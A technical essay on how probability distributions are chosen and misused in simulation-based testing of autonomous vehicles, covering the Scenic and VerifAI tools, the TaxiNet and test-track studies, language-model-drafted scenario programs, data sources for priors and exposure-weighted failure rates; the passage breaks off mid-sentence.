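In their paper on parallel search, Viswanadha and colleagues treated Halton points as approximately random samples and computed 95% confidence intervals from them. They used the intervals only to compare five parallel simulators with one. Across seven scenarios, the intervals from five simulators were 0.44 to 0.61 times as wide, about what one would expect from running three to five times as many tests. Treating the points as random did little harm because the researchers claimed no failure probability.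 A tester who wants both even coverage and a valid error estimate can run the sequence several times, shifting all of it by an independent random amount each time, and estimate the error from how much the averages vary.

### Dropped runs, reused seeds and early stopping

Even with Scenic's own sampler, the runs that are counted may not follow D, partly because some simulations crash or take too long. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark that uses VerifAI's samplers. The example settings in its documentation, *Falsification of Driving Systems*, stop a simulation after 40 seconds and allow up to five retries. That is reasonable when searching for failures, but in an estimate, dropping unfinished runs can remove the hardest scenes, because a scene with many vehicles takes longer to simulate and may also be harder for the system.

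Suppose a tester draws 1,000 scenes, 30 simulations time out, and the other 970 pass. Leaving out the 30 gives a lower bound of 0.993 on the pass probability at 99.9% confidence. Counting them as failures lowers the bound to about 0.95. The second bound holds however those runs would have ended, while the first depends on them resembling the rest.

Broken runs can also stay in the count. In the Apollo tests, the software sometimes failed to receive its route, so the car hardly moved. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore checked whether the car had traveled at least 11 meters. In the situation with the encroaching car, 8 of the 76 Halton runs failed this check. If all eight were broken tests, removing them would change the share of runs with a distance violation from 39% to between 32% and 44%, depending on how many of the eight were among the 30 violations.

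Some settings discard the information needed for this correction. An example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* saves only the samples that violated the specification, so the error table shows how many tests failed but not how many ran. VerifAI also accepts a time limit instead of a number of tests. Long simulations are more likely to be running at the deadline, so the result depends slightly on whether the tool counts the last run.

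A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and reusing it produces the same draws. This helps engineers reproduce a failure, but it can make a sample look larger than it is. If five parallel simulators start from the same seed and each runs the same 200 scenes, the tester has 1,000 passing runs but only 200 independent ones. The bound at 99.9% confidence is then 0.966 instead of 0.993. Engineers can reuse a seed to compare two versions of the software, because both versions face the same scenes. But if they have fixed the software until it passes those scenes, they need new ones to estimate its satisfaction probability.

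Stopping rules can bias the result in either direction. If 2% of independent draws fail and the tester stops at the first failure, the estimated failure rate (one divided by the number of tests) averages about 8%. If the tester instead repeats batches of 1,000 until one has no failures, the component looks more reliable than it is. A batch with no failures gives a lower bound of 0.997 on the pass rate at 95% confidence. A component with a pass rate just below 0.997 has about a 5% chance of producing such a batch in one try, but a 40% chance in up to ten tries. Fixing the number of tests in advance, as ScenicProver does, helps only if the tester also counts every batch.

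Rerunning only the failures has a similar effect. If a scene makes the system fail half of the time, and the tester records a failure only if the rerun also fails, the recorded failure rate for that scene drops from one half to one quarter.

### TaxiNet: estimates and search results in one study

TaxiNet was an experimental Boeing system that steered an aircraft along a runway. A neural network used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane was from the centerline and which way it pointed, and a conventional controller used these estimates to steer. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps in the training data.

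The Scenic program drew the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the scenes had no rain and one of six cloud types, and the rest had rain with a matching cloud type. The plane started up to 8 meters from the centerline, up to 30 degrees off course and anywhere along 2,000 meters of runway. TaxiNet then controlled the plane for 30 seconds. To pass, the plane had to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in the first ten seconds and stay within that distance.

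In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet passed 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Both figures estimate probabilities under the program's distribution, and the first has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. They don't estimate how often TaxiNet would pass or leave the runway at an airport, where few planes would start taxiing 8 meters off the centerline.

The team then looked for causes. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and veered off near 1,450 meters, where an intersecting runway hid the markings. Its performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, and the team suspected the plane's shadow. They ran a cloudless scenario at evenly spaced times chosen by Halton sampling, once with shadows and once without, and the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. Even spacing suited this experiment because the team was looking for a cause, not estimating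 how often failures occur. When they replaced the network's estimates with the plane's true position, every failed case they retested passed, so the controller was not at fault.

Retraining on new images from the same program raised the pass rate to 82%, again over about 4,000 runs. Choosing the training images with the Halton sampler gave 83%, and overrepresenting the intersection and the start of the runway gave 86%. The share of runs that left the runway fell to 3.9%, 0.6% and 0.5%, respectively. These percentages also estimate probabilities, as long as the test runs were still drawn at random from the original program. The gap between 82% and 83% is within sampling error. Compared with the other two networks, the one with the 86% pass rate did better near the intersection but worse on the rest of the runway, so its lead depends on how often planes start near the intersection.

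The team also used the cross-entropy sampler to search for failures of the first retrained network. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler put 79% of its probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 meters, which made up 10% of starts under the original program. This points to a weak spot, but it does not mean that 79% of failures occur there or that 79% of starts there fail. Adding images from this learned distribution to the training set left the pass rate at 82%, while adding the same number of ordinary images raised it to 85%.

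### From simulated scenes to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), compared simulated tests with runs of a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car, a Lincoln MKZ with Apollo 3.5, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross and hesitated. The Scenic program drew three values uniformly: a starting delay of 7 to 15 seconds, a walk of 4 to 7 meters before the hesitation, and a hesitation of 1 to 3 seconds. The specification required the centers of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 meters apart.

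The team sampled 1,294 simulated cases from the program, and about 2% violated the specification. Because the cases were sampled this way, the 2% estimates the probability of a violation over the program's uniform ranges, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 2.9%. The team then picked seven cases by hand for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failures, and two that had passed and were surrounded by safe cases. They left out another group of failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce the long starting delays.

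A dummy on a motorized platform played the pedestrian in 23 track runs. In the two cases that had failed in simulation, the car violated the specification in 5 of 8 runs and hit the dummy in one of those 5. In the other five cases, the car stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). In the remaining run, from a case close to the failing ones, the car came within 1.94 meters of the dummy, compared with 5.85 meters in simulation.

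The study shows that a simulated failure can lead engineers to a real one. But a single simulated outcome is a weak guide to what will happen on the track, since the same case produced minimum distances from about 3 to 14 meters in different track runs. Five simulations with identical settings also produced different traces. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

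The track results cannot be used to estimate how often the car fails, because the team chose the cases for their simulated outcomes. The car violated the specification in 6 of 23 track runs, or 26%, but cases that had failed in simulation made up two of the seven tested on the track and only about 2% of those simulated. The car violated the specification in 5 of 8 runs of those two cases and 1 of 15 runs of the others. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the simulations gives 0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15, or about 8%. Nearly all of that comes from the single violation in a case chosen for being close to failure. The two safest cases are probably more typical of the remaining 98%, but they were run only five times in total. Those runs had no violations, which at 95% confidence is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. To estimate the frequency on the track, the team would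 have needed to draw cases at random from the program. Repeating all 1,294 simulated cases there, at 10 to 15 minutes per run, would have taken between 215 and 325 hours.

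## Who chooses the probabilities?

In the pedestrian test with the Lincoln, the simulated failure rate of about 2% holds for the uniform ranges that Fremont and colleagues chose when they wrote the program. In other projects, some of the numbers come from a library or benchmark developer, an organization that supplies driving data, a standards body, or a language model that drafts the code. These sources draw on different information about traffic, and some benefit from an easy distribution and others from a hard one.

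### What each party knows and gains

The engineer who writes the scenario program makes most of the choices. Engineers usually know the system and the simulator well, but they may not know how often a pedestrian hesitates for two seconds. Often they also belong to the team that developed the component. In the ScenicProver study, for example, Vin and colleagues supplied both the braking system and the traffic around it. Such a team benefits from a hard distribution while debugging, because it wants to find failures, but from an easy one when it has to report a satisfaction probability to a customer or a regulator.

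Even an honest team can bias the failure rate by checking only the failures for realism. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scenes are unrealistic and that the system fails in 5% of realistic and unrealistic scenes alike. The team reviews the 50 failures and removes the 5 that are unrealistic. The failure rate falls from 5% to 4.5% (45/995). If the team had also reviewed the passes, it would have removed another 95 scenes, and the rate would have stayed at 5% (45/900). The bias grows if reviewers mistake realistic failures for unrealistic ones.

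It helps if different people build the system and write the scenario program. Boeing built TaxiNet, for example, and the Berkeley team wrote the program used to test it. But the Berkeley team then retrained the network on images from the same program, so the 82% pass rate is for a network that had been trained on the test distribution.

Library authors know the simulator, but because they write for every user, they don't have a particular road in mind. They gain little from a pass or a failure and mainly want programs to run. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that turns crash reports into Scenic programs. If a report omits the speed, the tool enters 10 m/s, and Safa and colleagues explain that such defaults keep every scenario executable. They chose another default to make the scenario difficult. If a report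 doesn't give the other vehicle's direction, the tool has it drive toward the ego vehicle, which they call the "highest risk configuration".

Benchmark authors benefit from hard distributions, since a benchmark that every system passes cannot rank systems. *ScenicRules* tests two driving agents against 19 rules, using a sampler that searches for failures. The agents broke at least one rule in 76.6% to 99.3% of samples, depending on the agent and the set of scenarios. The paper presents this as evidence that the benchmark works. Because the sampler searches for failures, these rates do not estimate how often the agents would break rules in ordinary traffic.

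Data providers know what happened on the roads where they recorded. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) takes the distributions of test parameters from driving data and lists the mileage and the rate of relevant events for each data source. That rate depends on which roads the vehicles used and what the provider counted as an event. A company that sells data benefits if customers believe the data are typical, and a carmaker that uses recordings from its own fleet is both provider and developer. Public bodies have less at stake, because they collect their figures for other purposes and have no reason to favor a particular car. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes earlier work that took reference statistics from OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Such sources can lack details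 of driver behavior. Weather records, for example, don't show how closely people follow each other in the rain.

Regulators and standards bodies mostly name conditions without giving their probabilities. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collects 123 scenario descriptions, including 52 from three United Nations vehicle regulations. In one of these 52 descriptions, the ego vehicle follows a car that suddenly swerves around a stationary motorcycle or truck. The description, as printed there, gives no speed, gap or frequency, so whoever turns it into a program has to add them. *Chat2Scenic* classes 121 of the 123 descriptions as safety-critical edge cases. A regulator has good reason to prefer hard cases, because the public will blame it if an approved car crashes. Manufacturers who comment on a draft regulation have an interest in tests that their cars can pass.

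### How often testers used realistic probabilities

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020. One cluster of 45 studies varied parameters that stay fixed during a run, such as the weather or a starting speed. Nine of the 45 used realistic distributions, taken from recordings of everyday driving or from field trials. The review counts the other 36 as using uniform distributions, including studies that mentioned no distribution. The count of nine may be slightly low, because the review elsewhere describes two more studies in the cluster that looked at parameter distributions before sampling.

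The review names six studies that estimated a failure rate, and all six are among the nine with realistic distributions. The review therefore doesn't show that four fifths of the failure probabilities published in those years rested on uniform priors. Most of the other studies searched for dangerous scenarios, for which uniform ranges are a reasonable choice. The uniform ranges become a problem when someone reuses a program from a search to estimate a probability.

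None of the 86 papers explicitly defined an operational design domain, although some gave a rough scope, such as highway driving. Readers therefore cannot check whether the limits of most of the uniform ranges match the system's intended operating conditions. The papers are at least six years old, and practice may have changed since.

### Natural and constructed distributions

A natural distribution describes a process that goes on whether or not anyone runs a test, such as cars arriving at an intersection at certain speeds or rain falling on a certain share of days. An engineer can get such a distribution wrong, and data can show the error. A constructed distribution exists only because a tester wrote it down, so testers can judge it only by its purpose. The TaxiNet program started many planes well off the centerline to see how the system recovers from bad starting positions, and no airport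 data could show that this choice was right or wrong.

*ScenicRules* constructs part of its benchmark by algorithm. For scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian, its program generator allows 3,232 combinations of maneuvers and positions. The algorithm chose 100 of them, at each step adding the combination that differed most from those already chosen. Every omitted combination differs from some chosen one in at most two of seven attributes. The paper calls this selection representative, meaning that it leaves no large gaps. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement* cites a different definition, under which a set of scenarios is representative if its distribution resembles that of the intended domain. The 100 programs were not meant to meet this definition, since a common combination and a very rare one can each appear once.

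Whether the distribution is natural or constructed matters when predicting what will happen on the road. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains how to use past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a tester records the camera's largest error in each of 99 independent traces. There is at least a 95% probability that the largest error in the next trace will be no larger than the 95th smallest of those values. This holds for any distribution, provided the next trace comes from the same one as the first 99. If the program models a natural distribution correctly and the simulator is accurate, the next real drive can count as the next trace. If the distribution is constructed, the bound applies only to another run of the simulation.

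Most scenario programs mix constructed and natural probabilities. An author may make the car ahead brake in every scene, which is constructed, and draw the braking strength from recorded traffic, which is natural. The resulting satisfaction probability applies to situations where the car ahead brakes. To turn it into a failure rate per kilometer, the tester also needs the exposure, which is how often a car ahead brakes like that.

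Natural distributions involve choices too. Suppose a car spends half of its time at 10 m/s and half at 30 m/s. A scene drawn from a random moment is equally likely to have either speed, but a scene drawn from a random kilometer has a 75% chance of the higher speed. Both distributions are natural, so a tester has to choose between them before estimating probabilities from data.

### What a uniform prior can mean

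A uniform prior is sometimes correct. If cars reach a traffic light at times unrelated to its cycle, every point in the cycle is equally likely when a car arrives. The probability then follows from how the traffic and the light work, and an engineer can check it by watching the intersection.

More often, a uniform prior means that the author knew the limits and nothing else. The idea that equal ignorance justifies equal probabilities runs into an old problem, which is that the answer depends on which quantity the author makes uniform. Take a speed v between 5 and 25 m/s. An engineer could just as well describe the same cars by their stopping distance, which is v²/(2a) if the car brakes at a constant rate a and we ignore the driver's reaction time. A traffic planner might use the time a car takes to cover 100 meters, which is 100/v. All three quantities have the same slowest and fastest cars,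 but making each one uniform gives different traffic:

| Uniform quantity | Share of cars above 20 m/s | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 25% | 15.0 m/s |
| Stopping distance | 37.5% | 17.2 m/s |
| Time to cover 100 meters | 6.25% | 10.1 m/s |

For the stopping distance, the share above 20 m/s is (25² − 20²)/(25² − 5²), or 225/600, and the braking rate cancels out. For the travel time, the range is 4 to 20 seconds, and only cars that take less than 5 seconds are faster than 20 m/s, so the share is 1/16. In general, if g(v) is uniform and g only rises or only falls, the density of the speed v is proportional to the absolute slope of g. If a braking system failed at every speed above 20 m/s and at no other speed, uniform priors on speed, stopping distance and travel time would give failure probabilities of 25%, 37.5% and 6.25%, and uniformity alone gives no reason to prefer one of these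 priors.

A uniform prior can also represent a share of settings. If a system passes in 90% of uniform draws, it passes in 90% of the box of parameter values the author chose. This result is clear and useful for comparing two versions of the software on the same box. But the percentage depends on the box's limits as well as on the choice of quantity. With the same failing speeds, raising the upper limit from 25 to 30 m/s increases the failing share from 25% to 40%.

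Uniform priors over many features produce a lot of extreme scenes. Suppose a program has ten independent features, and call a value extreme if it lies in the lowest or highest 5% of its range. With uniform priors, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of scenes contain at least one extreme value. With bell curves cut off at three standard deviations, only about 4% do. The extra extreme scenes help in a search for failures, but they can make the satisfaction probability much lower than it would be in normal traffic. Uniform priors can also make it higher, if the system is weakest in the middle of the ranges.

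A scenario program's author makes assumptions before assigning probabilities, by choosing which parameters describe the situation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) proposes a way to test these assumptions. The tester simulates a scenario as recorded, simulates it again from its parameters alone, and compares the outcomes. For example, if a recorded driver braked gently and then hard, but the program has only one number for braking strength, the two simulations may end differently. In that case, no distribution over that number can reproduce the recorded traffic.

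### Ranges and probabilities in OpenSCENARIO

Scenic requires an author to choose a distribution, but other languages let the author leave more unspecified. ASAM, an automotive standards association, publishes two formats for exchanging scenarios between tools, OpenSCENARIO XML and the newer OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language).

The XML format can specify probabilities. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* lists normal, log-normal and uniform distributions, and sets of values with a probability for each. The author can also set the number of test runs and a random seed. As the title suggests, these settings go into a distribution file, so two companies can run the same scenario with different distributions. A test report therefore has to name both the scenario and the distribution file. Each of the listed random distributions covers a single parameter, so on their own they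 cannot express a link between parameters, such as slower traffic in rain.

The format also supports deterministic variation, in which the tool runs through lists of values and can try every combination across lists. Nothing is drawn at random, but a pass rate over all combinations still weights each one equally, so halving the step size between 5 and 10 m/s would nearly double the weight of slow cars.

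In the DSL, an author writes constraints. One example in ASAM's *Annex C* is

```
keep(v2_start_speed in range(5, 60, 5))
```

which limits the second car's starting speed to steps of 5 between 5 and 60. The line excludes other speeds but gives no probabilities for those that remain. This fits the definition of a logical scenario in ASAM's *3 Terms and definitions*, which mentions a range of values "that can be selected" but not how likely each value is.

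Scenario authors who want probabilities in the DSL have to add them. ASAM's *Annex C*, an informative (non-binding) part of the standard, illustrates the syntax with a weighted list of 30% cars, 30% trucks and 40% motorcycles, a mix that would be unusual in most places. It treats normal, uniform and Poisson distributions as outside the standard's scope and leaves them to external code. ASAM's *3 Parameter distributions*, a guide for moving from the older format to OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0, did the same.

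If neither the author nor another rule in the project fixes the probabilities, the tool that solves the constraints does. The braking program from earlier, with its minimum gap of two seconds, shows how much freedom this leaves. Consider three solvers that obey its limits on speed and gap:

- The first draws the speed uniformly and then a gap from those still allowed. The mean speed is 15 m/s, and 25% of cars go faster than 20 m/s.
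- The second draws uniformly from all allowed pairs, as Scenic does when it rejects the others. The mean speed falls to 11.7 m/s, and 6.25% of cars exceed 20 m/s.
- The third draws a gap between 10 and 50 meters and then a speed from those still allowed. The mean speed is 10 m/s, and about 3.4% of cars exceed 20 m/s.

A fourth solver could return the same valid pair every time. All four would produce correct concrete scenarios, and any of the first three might be enough to find out whether a car can fail at all. For a satisfaction probability, however, the tester has to know which tool and version drew the samples. ASAM lists both regulators and developers of automated vehicles among the DSL's intended users. If a regulator and a developer run the same file in different tools, they may get different probabilities for the same car without either having made a mistake.

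### Programs drafted by language models

A language model has no stake in the result, though the person who writes its prompt may. It has no traffic counts for the road in question unless someone supplies them. Its probabilities come from its training data, the examples in the prompt, or defaults in the surrounding software.

Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes (2023), in *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write Scenic code from one- or two-sentence English descriptions. They found only 32 Scenic programs with such descriptions in the language's public repository, and used 16 as examples and 16 as tests. They point out that the code contains ranges for distances and speeds that the descriptions leave out. About twelve examples fit into the first prompt, so these probably strongly influenced the ranges GPT-4 wrote.

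One of the researchers played the user, watching simulated scenes and asking for changes. Eight of the 16 test scenarios ended in success, which meant that the scenes looked right to this user. The user could check whether the scenes fit the description, but could not tell from a handful of them whether a speed range was realistic. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a user sees crashes in some runs because the ego vehicle is too fast, and asks for a speed of no more than 10. The request is harmless if the goal is to build a scenario with a scripted car. If the user were estimating how safe the car is, the request would remove runs from the distribution because they ended in failure.

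ScenicNL (Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) drafts Scenic programs from police crash reports. Safa and colleagues report that it chains several prompts and feeds compiler errors back to the language model until the syntax is correct, but that its programs do not always match the crash descriptions. Compiler feedback cannot correct a poorly chosen prior, since `Range(5, 25)` and `Range(15, 25)` both compile.

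*ScenicRules* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to write near-accident scenarios from California collision reports. The prompt explains how to declare a range and gives an example, 7 to 10 m/s for the ego vehicle's speed. It also tells the model not to add comments, so the finished programs include no reasons for their numbers. The paper reports that the programs typically needed only "minor human refinement", and the remaining errors it describes concern positions and complex behaviors. It doesn't compare the ranges with traffic data, either for these programs or for its other scenarios, which a conventional program generator wrote. In the printed example, all cars drive at 6 to 11 m/s, which is at most 40 km/h. Ranges that haven't been checked against traffic data may be good enough for a benchmark that searches for failures.

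Safa and colleagues limited the language model's role more strictly. GPT-4o mini reads a crash report and a sketch and fills in a form with the weather, the road type, and each vehicle's position and behavior. A fixed template then turns the form into Scenic code. The form defined in the paper has no field for speed. The template widens a base speed of 10 m/s to a range of 8 to 12 m/s and starts the vehicles 15 to 20 meters from a reference point. It sets daytime to noon and nighttime to 10 pm, so no test takes place at dusk.

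The model's forms were 99% accurate when compared with forms that people had filled in for 50 crashes. This figure does not cover speeds, which neither set of forms includes. In one of the crashes, a head-on collision, a helicopter took a driver to a trauma center, and the printed summary gives no speed for either car. The default range is 29 to 43 km/h, which may be far from the actual speeds. The team generated 2,000 variations per scenario and had two people rate how well 20 samples matched the original crash. A tester could compute a narrow confidence interval from 2,000 runs, but it would apply to a speed range that did not come from the crash.

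Chat2Scenic (2026) builds a program piece by piece. It first looks for a map, the weather and a car model in the description. If its confidence in one of these is below 0.6, it uses a default (Town05, a clear noon or a Lincoln MKZ). A description that doesn't mention the weather therefore leads to a program in which it never rains. For most of the remaining code, Chat2Scenic gives the language model the three most similar snippets from official Scenic sources, so ranges from old examples can end up in new programs. If many programs use similar speeds, those speeds may come from the same few files, in which case their agreement isn't evidence about traffic.

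Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the tested models, and 76.4% of its 123 programs ran. A human evaluator compared these with their descriptions and gave them an average score of 76.1%. The score for weather and time of day was 96%, the highest of any layer. Presumably, a program that always sets sunny weather gets full marks if the description doesn't mention the weather. Gao and colleagues did not compare the distributions in the programs with real traffic, so even if a newer model's programs always compiled, we still wouldn't know whether their distributions were realistic.

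An engineer could check the distribution with little extra work by comparing histograms of the sampled and recorded speeds and gaps. Prompting the model for the same scenario ten times would show how much its ranges vary. The prompt could also require a comment beside each range giving its source or marking it as a guess.

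## Where can priors on traffic and weather come from?

The braking program draws the gap to the car ahead from `Range(5, 50)`. To replace that guess with a measured distribution, an engineer needs records of real gaps, and each kind of record covers different drivers, roads and hours.

### What each kind of record samples

Naturalistic driving records come from cars that carry sensors on everyday trips. They give speeds, gaps, braking and the movements of nearby vehicles. They cover only drivers who volunteered, and they contain few crashes. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes a University of Michigan data set of 213,309 miles (about 343,000 km) and notes that tests taken from such data mostly repeat uneventful driving. The American SHRP 2 database, which *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* cites, has separate sets for crashes, near-crashes and baseline driving, and a prior for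 ordinary traffic has to come from the baseline set.

Other recordings are more controlled. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses 63 hours of data from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a prescribed 50-kilometer route six times. A search for tags such as "leading vehicle" together with "decelerating" found 1,300 cases of a car braking ahead, 297 cut-ins and 291 cases of a slower vehicle ahead. That is 4.7 cut-ins per hour, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 5.3 if cut-ins are independent. The interval doesn't account for other routes or less experienced drivers. A rate per kilometer is harder to get because one of the published figures may be wrong. Six laps by twenty drivers make 6,000 km, which in 63 hours means an average of 95 km/h, and that is fast for a route that includes urban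 roads.

How the recorded driver drives also affects what the car records. Someone who leaves long gaps probably gets more cut-ins than someone who follows closely. If the recorded driver followed closely, an automated car that keeps a three-second gap may get more cut-ins on the same road than were recorded.

Roadside cameras and drones record the positions, speeds, gaps and lane changes of every vehicle that passes one site, including those whose drivers would never join a study. They miss what happens before and after the site. Drones also usually fly in daylight and calm, dry weather, so a prior fitted to drone data may contain no rain.

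Weather stations record rain, temperature, wind and sometimes visibility by the hour at one place, but not how many people drive in those conditions. Suppose it rains in 10% of daytime hours and 20% of nighttime hours, with days and nights equally long. The station then records rain 15% of the time. If 85% of kilometers are driven by day, only 11.5% of kilometers are driven in rain, and a program meant to represent kilometers should use that figure.

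Traffic counters provide the missing weights. They sample vehicles passing a point and give hourly volumes, often with speeds and vehicle types. They don't record pedestrians or maneuvers, and most small streets don't have them. A counter gives the distribution of speeds per kilometer driven, while a single drone image gives the distribution at a random moment.

Crash databases sample reported crashes, so they omit near misses and many minor collisions. They describe the road, the weather and the maneuvers, but often lack reliable speeds. According to *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026), the US road safety agency NHTSA used one such database to define 37 types of pre-crash scenario. Among police-reported crashes in which a light vehicle performed the critical action, about 34% were rear-end conflicts, 23% crossing-path conflicts, 13% lane-change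 conflicts and 11% road departures.

These are shares of crashes, and shares of driving can look quite different. By Bayes' rule,

P(rain | crash) = P(crash | rain) · P(rain) / P(crash).

If 10% of kilometers are rainy and rain triples the crash risk per kilometer, 25% of crashes happen in rain. An engineer who copied that 25% into a scenario program would make rain two and a half times too common. To correct it, the engineer would need the crash risk in rain, and calculating that risk requires knowing how much people drive in rain. Crash records also describe the crashes of human drivers, so they may lack situations that are hard only for a camera and a neural network.

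Expert judgment can cover conditions that nobody has recorded, but it is limited to what the experts remember or have read. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement* suggests turning statements such as "most operations occur on highways during daytime" into probabilities, or into upper and lower bounds if the experts can give only ranges. It also assigns each judgment a strength, measured as a number of equivalent observations. A judgment with a strength of 20 observations outweighs ten recorded scenes but has very little effect when there are ten thousand.

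### Fitting a joint distribution

Speed, gap and weather depend on each other, so the engineer needs their joint distribution. A histogram is the simplest way to get one. It divides each feature into bins and uses the share of recordings in each combination of bins as that combination's probability. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Four features with ten bins each give 10,000 combinations, so the 1,300 recordings of a braking car would leave at least 8,700 of them empty, and the program would never generate a scene from those.

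A kernel density estimate spreads each recording over nearby values. For one feature with recorded values x₁ to xₙ, it is

f(x) = (1/nh) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where K is usually a bell curve and the bandwidth h sets its width. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (2021) recommends the method because nobody knows the shape of the true distribution in advance. It also needs more data as features are added, so *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022) first reduces the number of parameters and then fits the density to the reduced set. A careless fit can give some probability to negative gaps, because the bell curves extend past zero.

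A Gaussian mixture adds up a few multivariate bell curves, each with its own weight, center and correlations. One component might describe city traffic and another highway traffic. The mixture needs far fewer parameters than a histogram, but the engineer has to choose the number of components, and a component fitted to a common pattern can absorb a rare one.

Instead of fitting a distribution, the engineer can also have Scenic pick whole recordings at random, so each draw's speed, gap and weather come from the same scene. This keeps every correlation but never produces a combination that wasn't recorded. With any of these methods, adding a `require` statement afterwards can distort the distribution, as the two-second rule did to the speeds in the braking program.

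Often no single source contains all the features. If a weather service reports rain for 20% of kilometers and a traffic survey reports that 30% of kilometers are driven at night, the share of rainy night driving could be anything from 0 to 20%. It would be 6% if rain and night driving were independent, but neither source shows that they are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a method for automatic trains. The modeler enters the distribution of each feature separately and describes dependencies as functions, such as temperature rising from winter to summer. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution consistent with both. This is much easier to maintain than a table with a probability for every combination, but the dependencies are the modeler's assumptions and still need to be checked against data.

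### Few observations in the tail

Systems that work well in ordinary traffic fail mostly in unusual scenes, which have the fewest recordings. Suppose 3 of the 297 recorded cut-ins left a gap of less than half a second to the car behind, and a braking system fails in exactly those cases. The estimated failure probability is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. A million simulations from the fitted distribution would reproduce the 1% precisely but would not narrow that interval.

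For values more extreme than any recorded, the probability depends largely on the fitting method. For example, a normal and a log-normal distribution for how hard the car ahead brakes could both have a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The normal distribution would give braking above 6 m/s² a probability of about 0.003%, and the log-normal about 0.5%, or 160 times as much. Even if the log-normal were correct, a set of 300 recordings would have about a one-in-five chance of containing no braking that hard.

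Kernel density estimates have the same problem. If the hardest of 300 recorded brakings is 5 m/s², the bell curve centred on it adds about 0.00014% to the estimated probability of braking harder than 6 m/s² when the bandwidth is 0.3 m/s². Doubling the bandwidth raises this to about 0.016%, roughly 110 times as much, though a plot of the whole distribution would look only a little smoother.

One remedy is to collect more of the rare cases, for example by searching a large fleet's data only for hard braking. The engineer then has to track how much driving the search covered, or the rare cases will look common. Another remedy is to fit the tail of the distribution separately and report the result for several plausible fits.

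### From one situation to a failure rate

Even a well-fitted scenario program usually describes only one kind of situation, so its result is P(failure | situation). To get a failure rate in use, the tester multiplies this by the situation's exposure e per kilometer and adds up all situations:

failures per kilometer = Σᵢ eᵢ · P(failure | situation i).

In a hypothetical example, engineers build two programs for a car that drives only on highways, one from crash reports and the other from ordinary highway driving.

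| Program | Failures in simulation | Exposure per million km | Failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 10% of runs | 2 occurrences | 0.2 |
| Ordinary driving | 1 in 100,000 runs of 10 km | 100,000 runs | 1 |

The ordinary program has a satisfaction probability of 99.999% and the crash program 90%, but ordinary driving causes five times as many failures. Reducing its failures by a quarter would prevent more failures than fixing the crash situation completely. This ranking could change if the failures differ in severity, or if the estimate for ordinary driving is based on a single observed failure. For one failure in 100,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 5.6 failures per million km.

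The exposure is often harder to estimate than the failure probability. A situation that occurs twice per million kilometers would appear 0.7 times on average in a data set the size of Michigan's (343,000 km), and about half of such data sets would not contain it. Estimating its exposure with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or 50 million kilometers of driving. A situation that never appears in 343,000 km could still occur up to nine times per million kilometers, at 95% confidence.

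*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) makes exposure part of the approval decision. For each severity level, it limits how many harmful events any one functional scenario may cause per hour of use. To check this limit, the evaluator needs the scenario's exposure and the probability of each concrete scenario within it. The paper proposes storing both with the scenario in a shared database, which makes the source of the numbers easier to trace. But the limit applies to each functional scenario separately, so splitting "cut-in" into "cut-in from the left" and "cut-in from the right" doubles the total rate allowed for cut-ins.

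Exposure also helps developers decide what to fix. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) contrasts a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead with one that fails to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing. Developers might accept the risk of the second failure if data support the claim that it is extremely unlikely.

For the sum to be correct, the situations must not overlap and must together cover all driving. If some of the 10-kilometer highway runs also contain the situation from the crash reports, the sum counts failures in the overlap twice. Situations without a program add nothing to the sum, which is the same as assuming the car never fails in them.

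### Operating conditions derived from data

Recent work derives the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, directly from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function αᵢ with values between 0 and 1 around each recorded condition. They combine these functions into a score,

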